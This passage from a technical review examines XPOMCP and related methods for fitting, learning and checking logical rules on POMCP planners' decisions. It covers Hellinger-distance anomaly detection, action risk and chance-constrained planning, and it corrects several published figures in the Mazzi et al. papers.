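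These numbers are sound as a description of the planner's behaviour. It needs a confidence of about 0.828 before it drives fast, which is useful for an expert to know, and the drop from 0.911 would alert an engineer who had an earlier rule for comparison. But the well-tuned planner's thresholds are not a standard of good driving either, because by the published numbers medium speed earns a higher reward even in a clear segment.

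The results were more encouraging for the battery problem, where the fitted threshold for recharging was 0.9897 at the proper c of 60, 0.9899 at 20 and 0.9897 at 5. In all three cases, the rule requires the robot to recharge at a station when its chance of not reaching the next one is more than about 1%. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that XPOMCP can produce a good rule even when the planner's settings are wrong.

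This is probably because the battery planner's errors shifted the threshold in both directions. At c = 5, the robot sometimes left a station without enough charge, which lowers the threshold, and sometimes recharged two or more times at the same station, which raises it. The errors in velocity regulation were also mixed, since the robot sometimes moved slowly when the path was clear, but there the reckless errors had more influence on the fit. Someone with only a faulty trace cannot tell from the fitted number which case applies. The published results give one fitted rule for each setting and no measure of spread, so small differences such as 0.911 versus 0.910 mean little.

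### What hard requirements can repair

A hard requirement stops the fitted rule from following bad decisions past a chosen limit, however many of them the trace contains. Without one, the rule for the tiger problem would apparently have opened a door after one roar instead of waiting for a lead of two.

In Rocksample, the expert set a minimum of 0.8 for the sampling threshold. When POMCP used 65,536 particles or more, the fitted threshold was between 0.818 and 0.835. With 32,768 or fewer, it was 0.800 or 0.801, so the minimum effectively determined the threshold, which would probably have been lower without it. The minimum worked as intended, but all of these thresholds are still below the break-even point of about 0.91.

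The method leaves numbers open because experts are less sure of them, but the expert still has to know roughly what they should be to protect the rule from a bad planner. A rough limit is easier to give than an exact threshold, but only the expert's knowledge of the task can justify it.

A hard requirement must also cover every way of satisfying the formula. In their 2021 paper, Mazzi and colleagues illustrate the velocity template with a rule that permits fast driving when p0 is at least 0.945 or the probability of heavy obstruction is at most 0.07. The first threshold meets the expert's floor of 0.9, but the floor does not apply to the second, so the robot with a 30% chance of a clear segment could still drive fast. The 2023 limit on collision risk leaves the same gap because it tests the risk only for a belief exactly at both thresholds, whereas the "or" lets the robot drive fast when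 just one condition holds. The rule fitted at c = 50 therefore permits the same move, at a collision risk of about 9.5% instead of the intended 5%.

Bramblett and Srivastava's method does not inherit a planner's mistakes, because it uses no trace, but it needs a trustworthy cost function instead.

### Choosing which beliefs to observe

A trace collected without a plan contains many near-identical steps and may have few near the planner's actual cut-off, where they would be most informative. Active XPOMCP, the method Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli present in *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (2022), lets the fitting program choose which data to collect. It runs the planner, feeds it observations and records the actions it picks.

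The program fits two rules at a time. It sets the strict rule's thresholds as close as possible to the beliefs at which the planner took the action. It sets the loose rule's thresholds as far from those beliefs as possible without the rule covering beliefs at which the planner did something else. In the six-step example, if the hard requirement is ignored, the strict threshold is 0.91 and the loose threshold is just above 0.88. The planner's real cut-off is probably between them.

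The program next tries to bring the planner to a belief inside this interval, for instance 0.895. If the robot drives fast at that belief, the strict threshold moves down to 0.895; otherwise, the loose threshold moves up to 0.895. Either way, the interval shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.015. In the experiments, the program stopped when the interval for every threshold was narrower than 0.02.

The program considers only beliefs that the agent could reach from its starting point. This makes the search much smaller, since most conceivable beliefs never occur, but it also means that some intervals can't be closed. In the tiger problem, for example, no sequence of roars leads to a belief of 0.90. A gap there does no harm if the agent never enters it.

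Mazzi and colleagues tested the method on velocity regulation, using a template with four thresholds and ten random seeds. They measured how well each rule predicted fast driving with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls when the rule predicts fast moves that did not happen or misses ones that did. Ordinary XPOMCP needed at least 60 runs to match Active XPOMCP's score with 10. Active XPOMCP also reached a higher maximum F1 score, 0.79 against 0.71. Its remaining errors included steps where the rule predicted fast driving but the robot went slowly.

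The advantage was largest for the two thresholds in the template's third condition, which allows fast driving when the probabilities of a clear segment and of a lightly obstructed one are both high enough. Few steps in an ordinary trace are relevant to such a narrow condition.

Active selection needs access to a working planner, so an investigator who has only a log cannot use it. It also doesn't correct mistakes that the rule inherits from the planner. If the planner mistakenly drives fast at 0.83, active selection will find that cut-off sooner and more precisely. Mazzi and colleagues report in their 2023 paper that the method cannot yet assess the risk of an action, and that they were working on extending it.

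### Learning the form of the rule as well

Active selection reduces the number of runs but still needs a template. In *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP*, Mazzi, Meli and colleagues (2023) learn complete rules from traces without one. They use inductive logic programming, which searches a large set of possible logical rules for ones that explain given examples. People supply a vocabulary of features, such as the distance to a rock, the probability that it is valuable and whether the robot has already sampled it. The program then selects the features for each rule and sets the thresholds.

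Each recorded step becomes an example. Suppose the robot sampled rock 2 when its belief gave rock 1 a 70% chance of being valuable and rock 2 an 80% chance. In the resulting example, the rule should select rock 2 and not rock 1 at this belief. Steps at which the robot sampled nothing are counterexamples. The learning program, ILASP, looks for the shortest rules that explain the most examples. It may leave some examples unexplained, much as MAX-SMT leaves some soft clauses unsatisfied.

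Mazzi and colleagues also filter the behaviour they learn from. They ran POMCP on 1,000 random scenarios for each problem and kept only the runs whose return was at least average. XPOMCP does not filter its traces this way and relies on hard requirements to deal with the bad decisions in them. Filtering brings the learned rules closer to good behaviour, but the average comes from the same planner's runs, so if the planner is poor throughout, its better runs may be poor too.

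The program learned from about 8,500 examples on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks that the robot should sample a target rock when it is at the rock's position, has not sampled the rock before and gives it at least a 90% chance of being valuable. This rule is close to the template that the experts wrote. Its 90% threshold is stricter than any that XPOMCP fitted for rocksample, although the grid and the number of rocks were different. The threshold is also coarser, because the method rounds probabilities down to steps of 10%.

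The program also found rules that the hand-written template did not cover. For example, the robot should check the rock it is standing on if the chance that the rock is valuable is 80% or less. After sampling at least a quarter of the rocks, it may leave the grid if a remaining rock is unlikely to be valuable or is five to eight moves away.

The battery rules, learned from about 29,600 examples, are less convincing. As Mazzi and colleagues interpret one of them, the robot should recharge when it is at a station, the next station is at least two steps away and the charge is probably 7 or lower. But they define the relevant feature as the probability that the charge is *at least* a given level. Under that definition, a full battery would also satisfy the condition, and the robot would recharge at almost any charge. Either the definition or the interpretation must be wrong, so someone still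 needs to read automatically learned rules carefully.

Overall, the rocksample rules explained more than 73% of the examples. They stopped changing once the learner had 80% of the data. The slowest rule to learn took about seven minutes and was chosen from 29,500 candidates.

Since such rules can be wrong, the method uses them only as advice. When a rule recommends an action, POMCP begins its search as if it had already tried that action ten times with excellent results. Further simulations can still lead it to choose another action. In rocksample on a 24 × 24 grid, the advice almost doubled the average return. In the battery problem, it made little difference at the original path length but raised the return by up to 20% on a path about twice as long.

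Mazzi and colleagues then learned rules from worse behaviour, using either below-average runs or runs from a planner with only 2,048 particles. The resulting advice reduced the return by less than 14% on grids smaller than 18 × 18, but still raised it by about 50% on the largest grid. This is good evidence that advice can tolerate poor training data. This evidence does not extend to rules that block actions, because a planner that cannot try an action gets no results that could show the rule is wrong.

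### Later work on learned rules

Most later work in this line has used learned rules to guide or explain agents. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) extends a 2024 method by Meli and colleagues whose rules ignored time. The newer rules have separate conditions for starting an action and for continuing it. If a valuable rock lies two cells to the east, the rules can suggest moving east twice, and the planner need not check them again until that sequence ends. People also have less to define, because the features come only from the model's description of how actions change the world. As in 2023, the method learns from runs with above-average returns and only steers the planner's search. It works with both POMCP and DESPOT.

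*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses similar rules to guide agents as they learn by trial and error with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) presents a method that learns rules for robot tasks from demonstrations. The method learns concepts in a set order and lets later rules build on earlier ones.

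Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, return to describing behaviour by learning rules from an agent's actions. They measure how well the rules match what the agent does, which they call the activation rate. They also measure how much two sets of rules differ in wording and meaning, to track how an agent's behaviour changes during training or how two agents come to behave alike. Comparing the velocity thresholds at different values of c serves a similar purpose on a smaller scale. A high activation rate shows only that a rule describes the agent's behaviour accurately, so rules learned from a reckless agent can also have a high rate.

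All of these methods still depend on people to choose the features used in the rules. The 2025 method assumes that the features are known in advance, and in the three 2026 papers the user or task designer defines them. In 2023, Mazzi and colleagues left the effect of badly chosen features to future work. In velocity regulation, for example, a learner without a length feature could not have found the expert's exception for very short subsegments, however many runs it had.

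## Measuring how far an action departs from a rule

A fitted rule divides the decisions in a trace into those that agree with it and those that violate it. This yes-or-no verdict is too coarse on its own. If the confidence threshold for fast driving is 0.910, a robot that drives fast violates the rule at a confidence of 0.905 and at 0.335, but only the second violation is concerning.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) gives the example of a rule that allows high speed when the probability of a collision is below 5%. Driving fast at 40% plainly breaks this rule, but driving fast at 5.2% may be reasonable, because the template is a simplification and may omit a factor that justified the speed. A fitted threshold can also be slightly off because the trace covers only some of the beliefs the agent will reach.

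Mazzi and colleagues distinguish approximation errors from unexpected decisions. Approximation errors fall close to the rule's boundary and occur because a short formula cannot describe everything the planner takes into account. Unexpected decisions lie further away. They may come from a fault in the planner or from a good reason that the template doesn't cover, such as the state of the rest of the path. To separate the two, the method needs a way to measure distance and a tolerance below which it accepts a violation.

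### The Hellinger distance

Since a belief is a probability distribution, the method needs a distance between distributions, and Mazzi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance. For two beliefs P and Q over the same states, it is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² ),

where the sum runs over the states. Each squared term equals Pᵢ + Qᵢ − 2√(PᵢQᵢ). Both beliefs sum to 1, so the whole sum is 2 − 2Σ√(PᵢQᵢ), and the formula simplifies to

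H(P, Q) = √( 1 − Σ √(PᵢQᵢ) ).

The remaining sum measures how much the two beliefs overlap. The sum is 1 when the beliefs are identical, so the distance is 0. It is 0 when no state is possible under both beliefs, so the distance is 1. In the tiger problem, suppose an agent opens a door at a confidence of 0.5 when the rule requires 0.966. The overlap is √(0.5 × 0.966) + √(0.5 × 0.034) ≈ 0.825, so the distance is √(1 − 0.825) ≈ 0.42.

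The fixed range from 0 to 1 makes it easier to set a tolerance, because 0.10 is always a tenth of the largest possible distance, however many states there are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way to compare distributions, has no upper limit and can become infinite when one belief gives zero probability to a state that has positive probability in the other. This would happen often in POMCP, where a state has zero probability whenever no particle represents it.

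The square roots make the Hellinger distance sensitive to changes in small probabilities. With two states, changing one state's probability from 0 to 0.01 gives a distance of about 0.071, ten times the distance for a change from 0.50 to 0.51.

### From two beliefs to a whole rule

A rule usually allows infinitely many beliefs, and the relevant distance is from the violating belief to the nearest of them. Mazzi and colleagues estimate this distance by randomly generating 1,000 beliefs that satisfy the rule, which they call representative beliefs, and calculating the distance from the violating belief to each one. If the smallest distance is at or above the tolerance, the step counts as an unexpected decision.

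The main example in the 2023 paper is the velocity regulation rule fitted at c = 90. It allows fast driving when p0, the probability that the segment is clear, is at least 0.910, or when p2, the probability that it is heavily obstructed, is at most 0.011. At one step, the robot drove fast with almost no information about the segment. Its belief (p0, p1, p2) was (0.335, 0.331, 0.334), where p1 is the probability of light obstruction.

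For a rule this simple, one can find the nearest allowed belief without sampling. To meet the second condition, p2 has to fall from 0.334 to 0.011. The change is smallest if p0 and p1 share the remaining 0.989 in their existing proportions, which gives (0.497, 0.492, 0.011). The overlap is then

√(0.335 × 0.497) + √(0.331 × 0.492) + √(0.334 × 0.011) ≈ 0.872,

and the distance is √0.128 ≈ 0.357. Meeting the other condition, by raising p0 to 0.910, would require a larger change, at a distance of 0.451. The belief is therefore about 0.357 from the rule.

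The paper's distance of 0.3526 is too small. Sampling error cannot explain this, because sampling can miss the nearest allowed belief and so can only overestimate the distance. The gap is also too big to come from rounding in the published numbers.

The likely explanation is that the table came from an earlier paper. Mazzi and colleagues printed the same beliefs and distances in 2021 for a slightly different rule. That rule set the limit on heavy obstruction at 0.013 and had a third condition, which allowed fast driving when p0 was at least 0.838 and p1 at least 0.132. The exact distance from that rule is 0.351, just below the printed figure, as one would expect from sampling. The same calculation for the six largest published distances gives:

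| Belief (clear, light, heavy) | Printed in both papers | Exact, 2021 rule | Exact, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335, 0.331, 0.334 | 0.3526 | 0.351 | 0.357 |
| 0.261, 0.461, 0.278 | 0.3090 | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| 0.671, 0.198, 0.131 | 0.1717 | 0.161 | 0.187 |
| 0.678, 0.228, 0.094 | 0.1389 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| 0.775, 0.196, 0.029 | 0.0411 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| 0.832, 0.127, 0.041 | 0.0347 | 0.021 | 0.070 |

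The mistake changes none of these six verdicts at the tolerance of 0.10 that Mazzi and colleagues use. The first four steps are unexpected decisions in every column, and the last two are approximation errors. But the last belief is twice as far from the 2023 rule as the paper reports.

All three papers write the distance as H², which normally means the squared distance, but their formula includes the outer square root. A reader who squared the distances because of this notation and kept the tolerance at 0.10 would flag only the first of the four unexpected decisions.

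### What 1,000 random beliefs can miss

With only three probabilities, sampling works fairly well. Its largest errors in the table, measured against the 2021 rule, are about 0.011 for the third belief and 0.013 for the sixth. In both cases, the nearest allowed belief is (0.838, 0.132, 0.030), which only just meets the third condition. If the program spreads its 1,000 representatives evenly over everything the rule allows, only about 28 will meet that condition. Sampling is therefore least reliable near narrow conditions, which experts tend to add when they refine a template to cover special cases.

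The problem becomes much worse with more states. The robot's full belief covers 6,561 combinations of difficulties, but the published distances are consistent with comparing only the three probabilities for the current segment. If the program had drawn full beliefs uniformly at random, the method would have failed. With thousands of states, a random belief is nearly always more than 0.3 from any belief the agent might hold, because it would have to match thousands of probabilities at once to be closer. Probably none of the 1,000 representatives would come within 0.10 of the agent's belief, so the program would flag even a tiny violation, and drawing a few thousand more would hardly help.

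For many templates there is a simple way around this. If a condition limits the probability of a single event, such as heavy obstruction in the current segment, the nearest allowed belief keeps the proportions among the states where the event holds and among those where it does not. The distance then depends only on the event's current probability p and the limit t:

√( 1 − √(p·t) − √((1 − p)(1 − t)) ).

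The result is the same for three states as for 6,561. When a rule joins several such conditions with "or", the distance from the rule is the smallest of the distances from each condition. Sampling is still useful for more complicated formulas because it only requires testing whether a belief satisfies the rule.

Neither approach covers violations that don't depend on probabilities. For example, the rocksample rule forbids sampling the same rock twice. A robot that does so breaks the rule whatever its belief, so there is no allowed belief from which to measure a distance. A program has to flag such steps separately.

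An overly cautious decision can also violate a rule. A robot that chooses medium speed at a confidence of 0.95 violates an "exactly when" rule, but its distance from the beliefs that allow fast driving is zero, because its belief already satisfies the formula for fast driving. To measure the violation, the program would have to generate beliefs at which the rule permits medium speed. Mazzi and colleagues describe only "beliefs that satisfy the rule", which leaves this case unclear, and the eight velocity regulation steps they list don't clarify it because all are fast moves.

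### Choosing the tolerance

In the tiger problem, Mazzi and colleagues could tune the tolerance against correct answers because an exact optimal policy shows which decisions were wrong. For each of three faulty values of c, they fitted rules on five traces and tried 100 tolerances between 0 and 0.5 on another 45. The tolerances with the best F1 scores were 0.061 at c = 85, 0.064 at c = 65 and 0.045 at c = 40. The reported detection accuracy is somewhat optimistic because they measured it on the same 45 traces they used to choose each tolerance.

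The exact values probably matter little. The supplement to the 2021 identification paper plots the distances of all the violations in one trace at c = 40, and they fall into three groups:

| Example from the group | What the rule requires | Typical distance in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Listening at a confidence of 0.8471 | At most 0.8470 | Near 0 |
| Opening a door at 0.860 | At least 0.966 | About 0.15 |
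| Opening a door at 0.5 | At least 0.966 | About 0.4 |

Listening at 0.8471 is correct, although the faulty planner's rule excludes it, while both openings are premature. Any tolerance between roughly 0.02 and 0.13 should separate the correct decisions from the errors. This range is wide because each roar changes the agent's belief by a large step, so it is little help in choosing a tolerance for problems in which beliefs vary smoothly.

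For velocity regulation, where no such answers exist, Mazzi and colleagues looked at the distances of the violations and chose a tolerance of 0.10. The distances again had a gap, between the fourth-largest (0.139) and the fifth (0.041), so any tolerance in that range would have flagged the same four steps. With a worse planner, there might be no gap, and the number of flagged steps would then depend on a tolerance chosen by eye.

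The 2023 paper uses a tolerance of 0.10 for shields in all four problems, but how far this lets a probability depart from its threshold varies greatly with the threshold. If the only condition were p0 ≥ 0.910, the tolerance would allow fast driving down to a confidence of about 0.814. Applied to the condition p2 ≤ 0.011, it allows fast driving until the probability of heavy obstruction reaches about 0.059, more than five times the stated limit. An expert would do well to convert a tolerance back into probabilities before accepting it, particularly if the rule is meant to limit risk.

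### Surprise rather than harm

A large distance means that a decision is unexpected under the rule, but not necessarily that it is dangerous, partly because the distance changes when the rule does. In the 2021 supplement, for example, the solver fitted a looser third condition to a shorter velocity regulation trace of 350 steps. This condition allowed fast driving when p0 was at least 0.714 and p1 at least 0.113. The belief (0.678, 0.228, 0.094) was then only 0.029 from the rule, so the program did not flag driving fast there. Under the rule fitted to the full trace, the same belief and action have a distance of 0.139 and count as an unexpected decision, even though the chance of a collision is the same.

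A mistaken template can give the best decisions the largest distances. Mazzi and colleagues imagine an expert who accidentally writes that the robot should drive fast only when it is confident that a segment is very hard to navigate. The most severe violation is then a fast move by a robot that is 99% sure its segment is uncluttered. If the rule requires a 90% probability of heavy obstruction and the robot puts that probability at 0.5%, the distance is about 0.79. Such an absurd result is still useful because it reveals the mistake in the template. But a program that treated the distance as a measure of danger would rank a sensible decision as the worst in the trace.

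The Hellinger distance also ignores how similar states are to each other. In the battery problem, the distance between a robot's belief that it certainly has 10 units of charge and a belief that it certainly has 9 is 1, the maximum. The distance between certainty of 10 units and certainty of an empty battery is also 1. If the next station is three segments away, 9 units are as safe as 10, but with an empty battery the robot fails as soon as it tries to move. Distinguishing these cases requires a calculation that includes the length of the journey and the rate at which the battery drains.

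## Measuring the probability that an action ends badly

To tell a nearly full battery from an empty one, a rule needs a number that depends on what an action is likely to lead to. Mazzi and colleagues use the action's risk, which they define as the probability of reaching an undesired state when the agent takes that action from its current belief:

r = Pr(undesired state | belief, action).

The expert decides which states count as undesired, such as a collision or a battery that dies between stations. Since the agent does not know its true state, the calculation averages over the states it might be in. With b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to state s,

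r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · Pr(undesired state | s, a).

Action risk can differ greatly between actions at the same belief. In the tiger problem, an agent that is 85% sure which door hides the treasure runs a 15% risk if it opens that door and no risk if it listens. In rocksample, the risk of sampling a rock is the probability that the rock is worthless.

### The chance of a collision

In velocity regulation, the risk of moving fast is the average of the three collision probabilities for high speed, weighted by the probabilities p0, p1 and p2 that the segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed:

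r = 0.028·p0 + 0.11·p1 + 0.25·p2.

The coefficients agree with the collision table in Mazzi's thesis. The same table gives 0.056·p1 + 0.14·p2 for medium speed and zero for slow.

For the eight violations of the c = 90 rule that Mazzi and colleagues list, the formula supplies the risk, which they do not report:

| Belief (clear, light, heavy) | Printed distance | Risk of moving fast |
|---|---|---|
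| 0.335, 0.331, 0.334 | 0.3526 | 12.9% |
| 0.261, 0.461, 0.278 | 0.3090 | 12.8% |
| 0.671, 0.198, 0.131 | 0.1717 | 7.3% |
| 0.678, 0.228, 0.094 | 0.1389 | 6.8% |
| 0.775, 0.196, 0.029 | 0.0411 | 5.05% |
| 0.832, 0.127, 0.041 | 0.0347 | 4.75% |
| 0.853, 0.126, 0.021 | 0.0109 | 4.3% |
| 0.826, 0.160, 0.014 | 0.0105 | 4.4% |

The two measures rank these moves in almost the same order, and the four whose distances exceed the tolerance of 0.10 are also the four most dangerous. The measures disagree on the fifth move, whose risk is just above the 5% limit that Mazzi and colleagues set. Its distance of 0.041 is well within the tolerance, so the program treats it as an approximation error. The program cannot detect the excess risk because it never compares the risk of the recorded belief with the limit.

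The good agreement also depends on a sensible template. Under the reversed template described earlier, the sensible fast move has a distance of about 0.79 but an action risk of only about 3%. An expert's mistake in the template cannot change the action risk, which depends only on the belief, the action and the collision table.

### Looking ahead to the next charging station

The collision formula covers a single move, while the battery rule looks ahead to the next station. For a station three segments away, Mazzi and colleagues give the chance of reaching it without recharging as

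success = 0.04·b1 + 0.36·b2 + (b3 + b4 + … + b10),

where bi is the probability that the battery holds i units. The action risk of driving on is 1 minus this number.

The coefficients follow from the 0.8 chance that a segment uses a unit of charge. Arriving at the station with nothing left is fine, so only the first two of the three segments matter. A robot with one unit succeeds only if neither of them uses any charge, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With two units, it fails only if both of them use charge, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Three units are always enough. (The paper's explanation for two units says that at least one segment must use no charge, without limiting this to the first two. With all three segments included, the figure would be 0.488.)

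The same reasoning works for other distances. With i units left and d segments to go, the robot succeeds if the first d − 1 segments use at most i − 1 units. For a station six segments away, the probability of success is 0.67 with five units, 0.26 with four and 0.06 with three.

Suppose the robot is at a station, the next one is three segments away, and the robot believes there is a 5% chance that it has two units of battery, a 90% chance that it has three and a 5% chance that it has four. Its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.36 + 0.95 = 0.968. The fitted rule requires a recharge below about 0.99, so the robot should recharge. If it had ruled out having zero or one unit, it could drive on only if the probability of having two were less than about 1.6%. An expert would find it hard to name that 1.6% directly. The formula lets the expert think about the chance of being stranded and use arithmetic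 to convert it into battery levels.

This kind of look-ahead is easy because the robot has no important choices to make between stations. It can check its gauge, but it can't recharge or stop. In velocity regulation, the chance of a collision over the next three moves is harder to write down because it depends on the speeds the planner will choose later.

### A 5% limit and the corner it checks

To limit risk, Mazzi and colleagues add a hard requirement to the template for fast driving:

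```
action SpeedF ⇔ p0 ≥ x1 ∨ p2 ≤ x2
where risk(x1, 1 − x1 − x2, x2) < 0.05
```

The function called risk is the collision formula. The requirement applies it to the belief in which p0 and p2 are exactly at their thresholds and p1 is the remainder. At c = 90, the thresholds are 0.910 and 0.011, so this belief is (0.910, 0.079, 0.011). Mazzi and colleagues call it the worst case, with p0 as low as possible and p2 as high as possible.

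But because of the "or" discussed earlier, each condition has to be safe by itself. If only p0 ≥ x1 holds, the worst belief puts all the remaining probability on heavy obstruction, and the risk is

0.028·x1 + 0.25·(1 − x1) = 0.25 − 0.222·x1.

At x1 = 0.910 this is 4.8%, so the first condition does respect the limit. Any threshold above about 0.901 would.

If only p2 ≤ x2 holds, the riskiest belief gives no probability to a clear segment. Its risk is 0.11·(1 − x2) + 0.25·x2, which is at least 11% whatever value the solver chooses for x2. So no choice of thresholds keeps the risk under this template within a 5% limit at every belief.

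The 11% case is unlikely to occur. A robot that starts with equal belief in the three difficulties and uses exact Bayesian updating would need about fifty reports from one segment to become 90% sure of light obstruction while p2 stayed near 0.011, but a whole run has only about 35 moves. Milder cases are more plausible. When p2 is 0.011, the risk passes 5% once p1 exceeds about 0.24, and one recorded fast move had p1 at 0.160 and p2 at 0.014.

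There is a second problem with the published figures. Mazzi and colleagues report the risk at the corner for each of their four fitted rules, and the numbers are lower than their own formula gives:

| Exploration constant c | Corner risk as printed | Corner risk from the printed formula | With 0.056 in place of 0.11 | Highest risk the rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.111 |
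| 90 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| 70 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.114 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.120 |

Replacing 0.11 with 0.056 reproduces three of the four printed values and comes within 0.001 of the fourth. In the collision table, 0.056 is the probability of a collision at medium speed in a lightly obstructed segment, so someone probably copied the wrong entry. The error matters at c = 50, where the correct coefficient gives 5.2% and a solver that enforced the printed formula would have rejected the rule. The program that fitted the rules therefore probably used the wrong coefficient too.

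The limit also doesn't cover medium speed. In their introduction, Mazzi and colleagues describe a requirement that the risk of colliding should never exceed 5%, but their template restricts only fast driving. When the robot's belief assigns equal probability to the three difficulties, medium speed carries a risk of (0 + 0.056 + 0.14)/3, or about 6.5%. Slowing from fast to medium, as the rule allows, would halve the risk but leave it above 5%, and only slow driving would bring it below that.

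All of this has a fairly simple repair, which is to put the action risk itself into the rule:

```
action SpeedF ⇔ 0.028·p0 + 0.11·p1 + 0.25·p2 ≤ x
where x ≤ 0.05
```

The solver can fit x as before. The limit now holds at every belief where the rule permits fast driving, and a matching line can be added for medium speed. The battery template already has this form, because it compares the calculated chance of success with a threshold. However, the fitted rule gives less insight into how the planner treats the problem, and a weighted sum is harder to discuss with a warehouse manager than "at least 91% sure that the segment is clear".

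### What a tolerance does to the limit

A rule that keeps every permitted action below 5% can still let riskier actions through if the program excuses small violations. With the usual tolerance of 0.10, the effect on risk differs from rule to rule:

| Rule | Highest risk under the rule | Highest risk within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, open at a confidence of 0.966 or more | 3.4% | 10.3% |
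| Rocksample, sample at 0.80 or more | 20% | 32% |
| Velocity regulation, fast if p0 is at least 0.910 | 4.8% | 6.9% |

The velocity row uses only the first condition because the second allows a risk of 11% even without a tolerance. In all three cases, the tolerance takes the risk past the limit the expert wrote as a hard requirement (10%, 20% and 5%).

How much this matters depends on which beliefs the agent can reach. In tiger it makes no practical difference, because the agent never reaches the beliefs that the tolerance adds. It is more worrying in rocksample, where the tolerance would allow a robot to sample at a confidence of 68%, which loses about 25 points on average.

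How roughly a template describes the planner is unrelated to how much danger is acceptable. A program could treat the two separately by applying the tolerance to the fitted rule and then using three multiplications to check the action risk of the actual belief against 5%, with no tolerance.

### Many small risks in one run

A 5% limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run to 5%. A run in velocity regulation has about 35 moves. If every move carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one collision would be

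1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.83.

This figure is an upper bound, because the robot does not always drive at the limit. But even on a path known to be clear, 35 fast moves would produce a collision in 63% of runs. To keep the risk of the whole run below 5% with the same limit on every move, an expert would have to set that limit at about 0.15%. That would forbid fast driving, since its risk is never below 2.8% per move. A 5% budget for the whole run would allow one fast move in a clear segment, because two carry a combined risk of 5.5%.

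Repeated moves in the same segment are not quite independent, because they share the same hidden difficulty. Under the belief (0.335, 0.331, 0.334), one fast move has a risk of 12.9%. Two fast moves in that segment would have a combined risk of 24.2% if they were independent, but the exact figure is 23.3% because collisions tend to cluster in the runs where the segment is obstructed. The difference is small here and grows with the number of moves.

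The recorded failures show that a limit in the rule is a poor predictor of how a run will go. As c fell from 103 to 50, the corner risk rose only from 3.6% to 5.2%, but the number of failed runs out of 100 rose from 0 to 31. The corner risk is the risk at the edge of what the fitted rule permits. The faulty planner often drove fast outside the rule, and the corner risk does not include those moves.

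The battery rule also limits the risk of each decision, not of a whole run. Its threshold permits a risk of about 1% for each stretch between stations. A path of 35 segments has six to twelve stretches, so a robot that took the full permitted risk on every stretch would fail in 6% to 12% of runs. In practice, failures would be much rarer, because a newly recharged robot has 10 units of charge and cannot run out within six segments. With c set to its proper value of 60, Mazzi and colleagues saw no failures in 100 runs.

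### Limiting the risk of a whole plan

A chance-constrained POMDP directly limits the risk of the run. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of ever failing, called the execution risk, is below a chosen bound. Execution risk depends on everything the agent will do later, whereas action risk depends only on the current belief and one action. Mazzi and colleagues point out this difference, say that the relationship between the two approaches is not trivial, and leave it to future work.

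Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, show how the two quantities fit together. Their planner calculates an immediate failure probability p for a belief and an action, which is the same idea as action risk. It then estimates the probability p′ of failing at some later time and combines them:

total = p + (1 − p)·p′.

The agent can fail now, or survive this step and fail later. If the probability of failure is 5% at each stage, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. The formula assumes that the two events are independent, the same simplification used for the 83% figure. The planner can also discount p′ so that distant failures count for less.

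The probability of a later failure, p′, is hard to compute because nobody can list all the possible futures. ConstrainedZero trains a neural network on simulated runs to predict p′ from a summary of the agent's belief. During planning, a tree search prefers actions with high expected reward whose estimated total risk is below a threshold. The search loosens the threshold if no action passes, and tightens it again when risks turn out lower than expected.

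Moss and colleagues tested the planner on a robot that has to work out where it is before stopping, on aircraft collision avoidance, and on underground storage of carbon dioxide. In 100 runs of each problem, the planner failed 1%, 0% and 5% of the time, against targets of 1%, 1% and 5%. Without the adaptive threshold, it failed 66%, 3% and 69% of the time, so a fixed limit on estimated risk performed very badly in two of the three problems. A sample of 100 runs is too small to distinguish a true failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. The planner usually meets its target but is not guaranteed to, because the search may loosen its threshold, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that this adaptation can lead to deviations.

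Estimates of later risk can also be wrong because the planner has not looked far enough ahead. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example for RAO*, an earlier algorithm for chance-constrained problems. RAO* assigns a low risk to situations it has not yet explored. In the example, half of all runs reach a place that always leads to a bad outcome, but the algorithm is stopped before examining it. RAO* reports a risk of 1/4, which is under the limit of 2/3, but the true risk is 3/4.

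Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this with a modified version of POMCP that initially sets the risk at 1 and lowers it only as simulations find futures with an acceptable total reward. Stopping early can therefore only make its estimate too high. Action risk in velocity regulation has neither problem because the collision formula involves no search.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object to chance constraints for a different reason, which is that they average over the observations the agent might receive. For example, two plans might each have a 5% risk of collision. Under the first, the robot faces a 5% risk whatever its sensors report. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that the sensor report leaves the robot with no risk and a 10% chance that it leaves the robot with a 50% risk. A constraint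 that allows an average risk of 5% accepts both plans.

Zhitnikov and Indelman instead set a minimum level of safety for each future belief and require that, with high probability, the agent meets it at every step. If at least 95% of possible futures must keep the risk at 5% or less, the second plan fails. They note that RAO* already avoids part of the problem by applying its limit from every later belief as well as from the start. A rule based on action risk avoids the averaging entirely because it judges each belief when the agent reaches it. By then, however, every available action may be dangerous, and a limit on single actions does nothing to keep the agent out of that position.

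### How bad the outcome is

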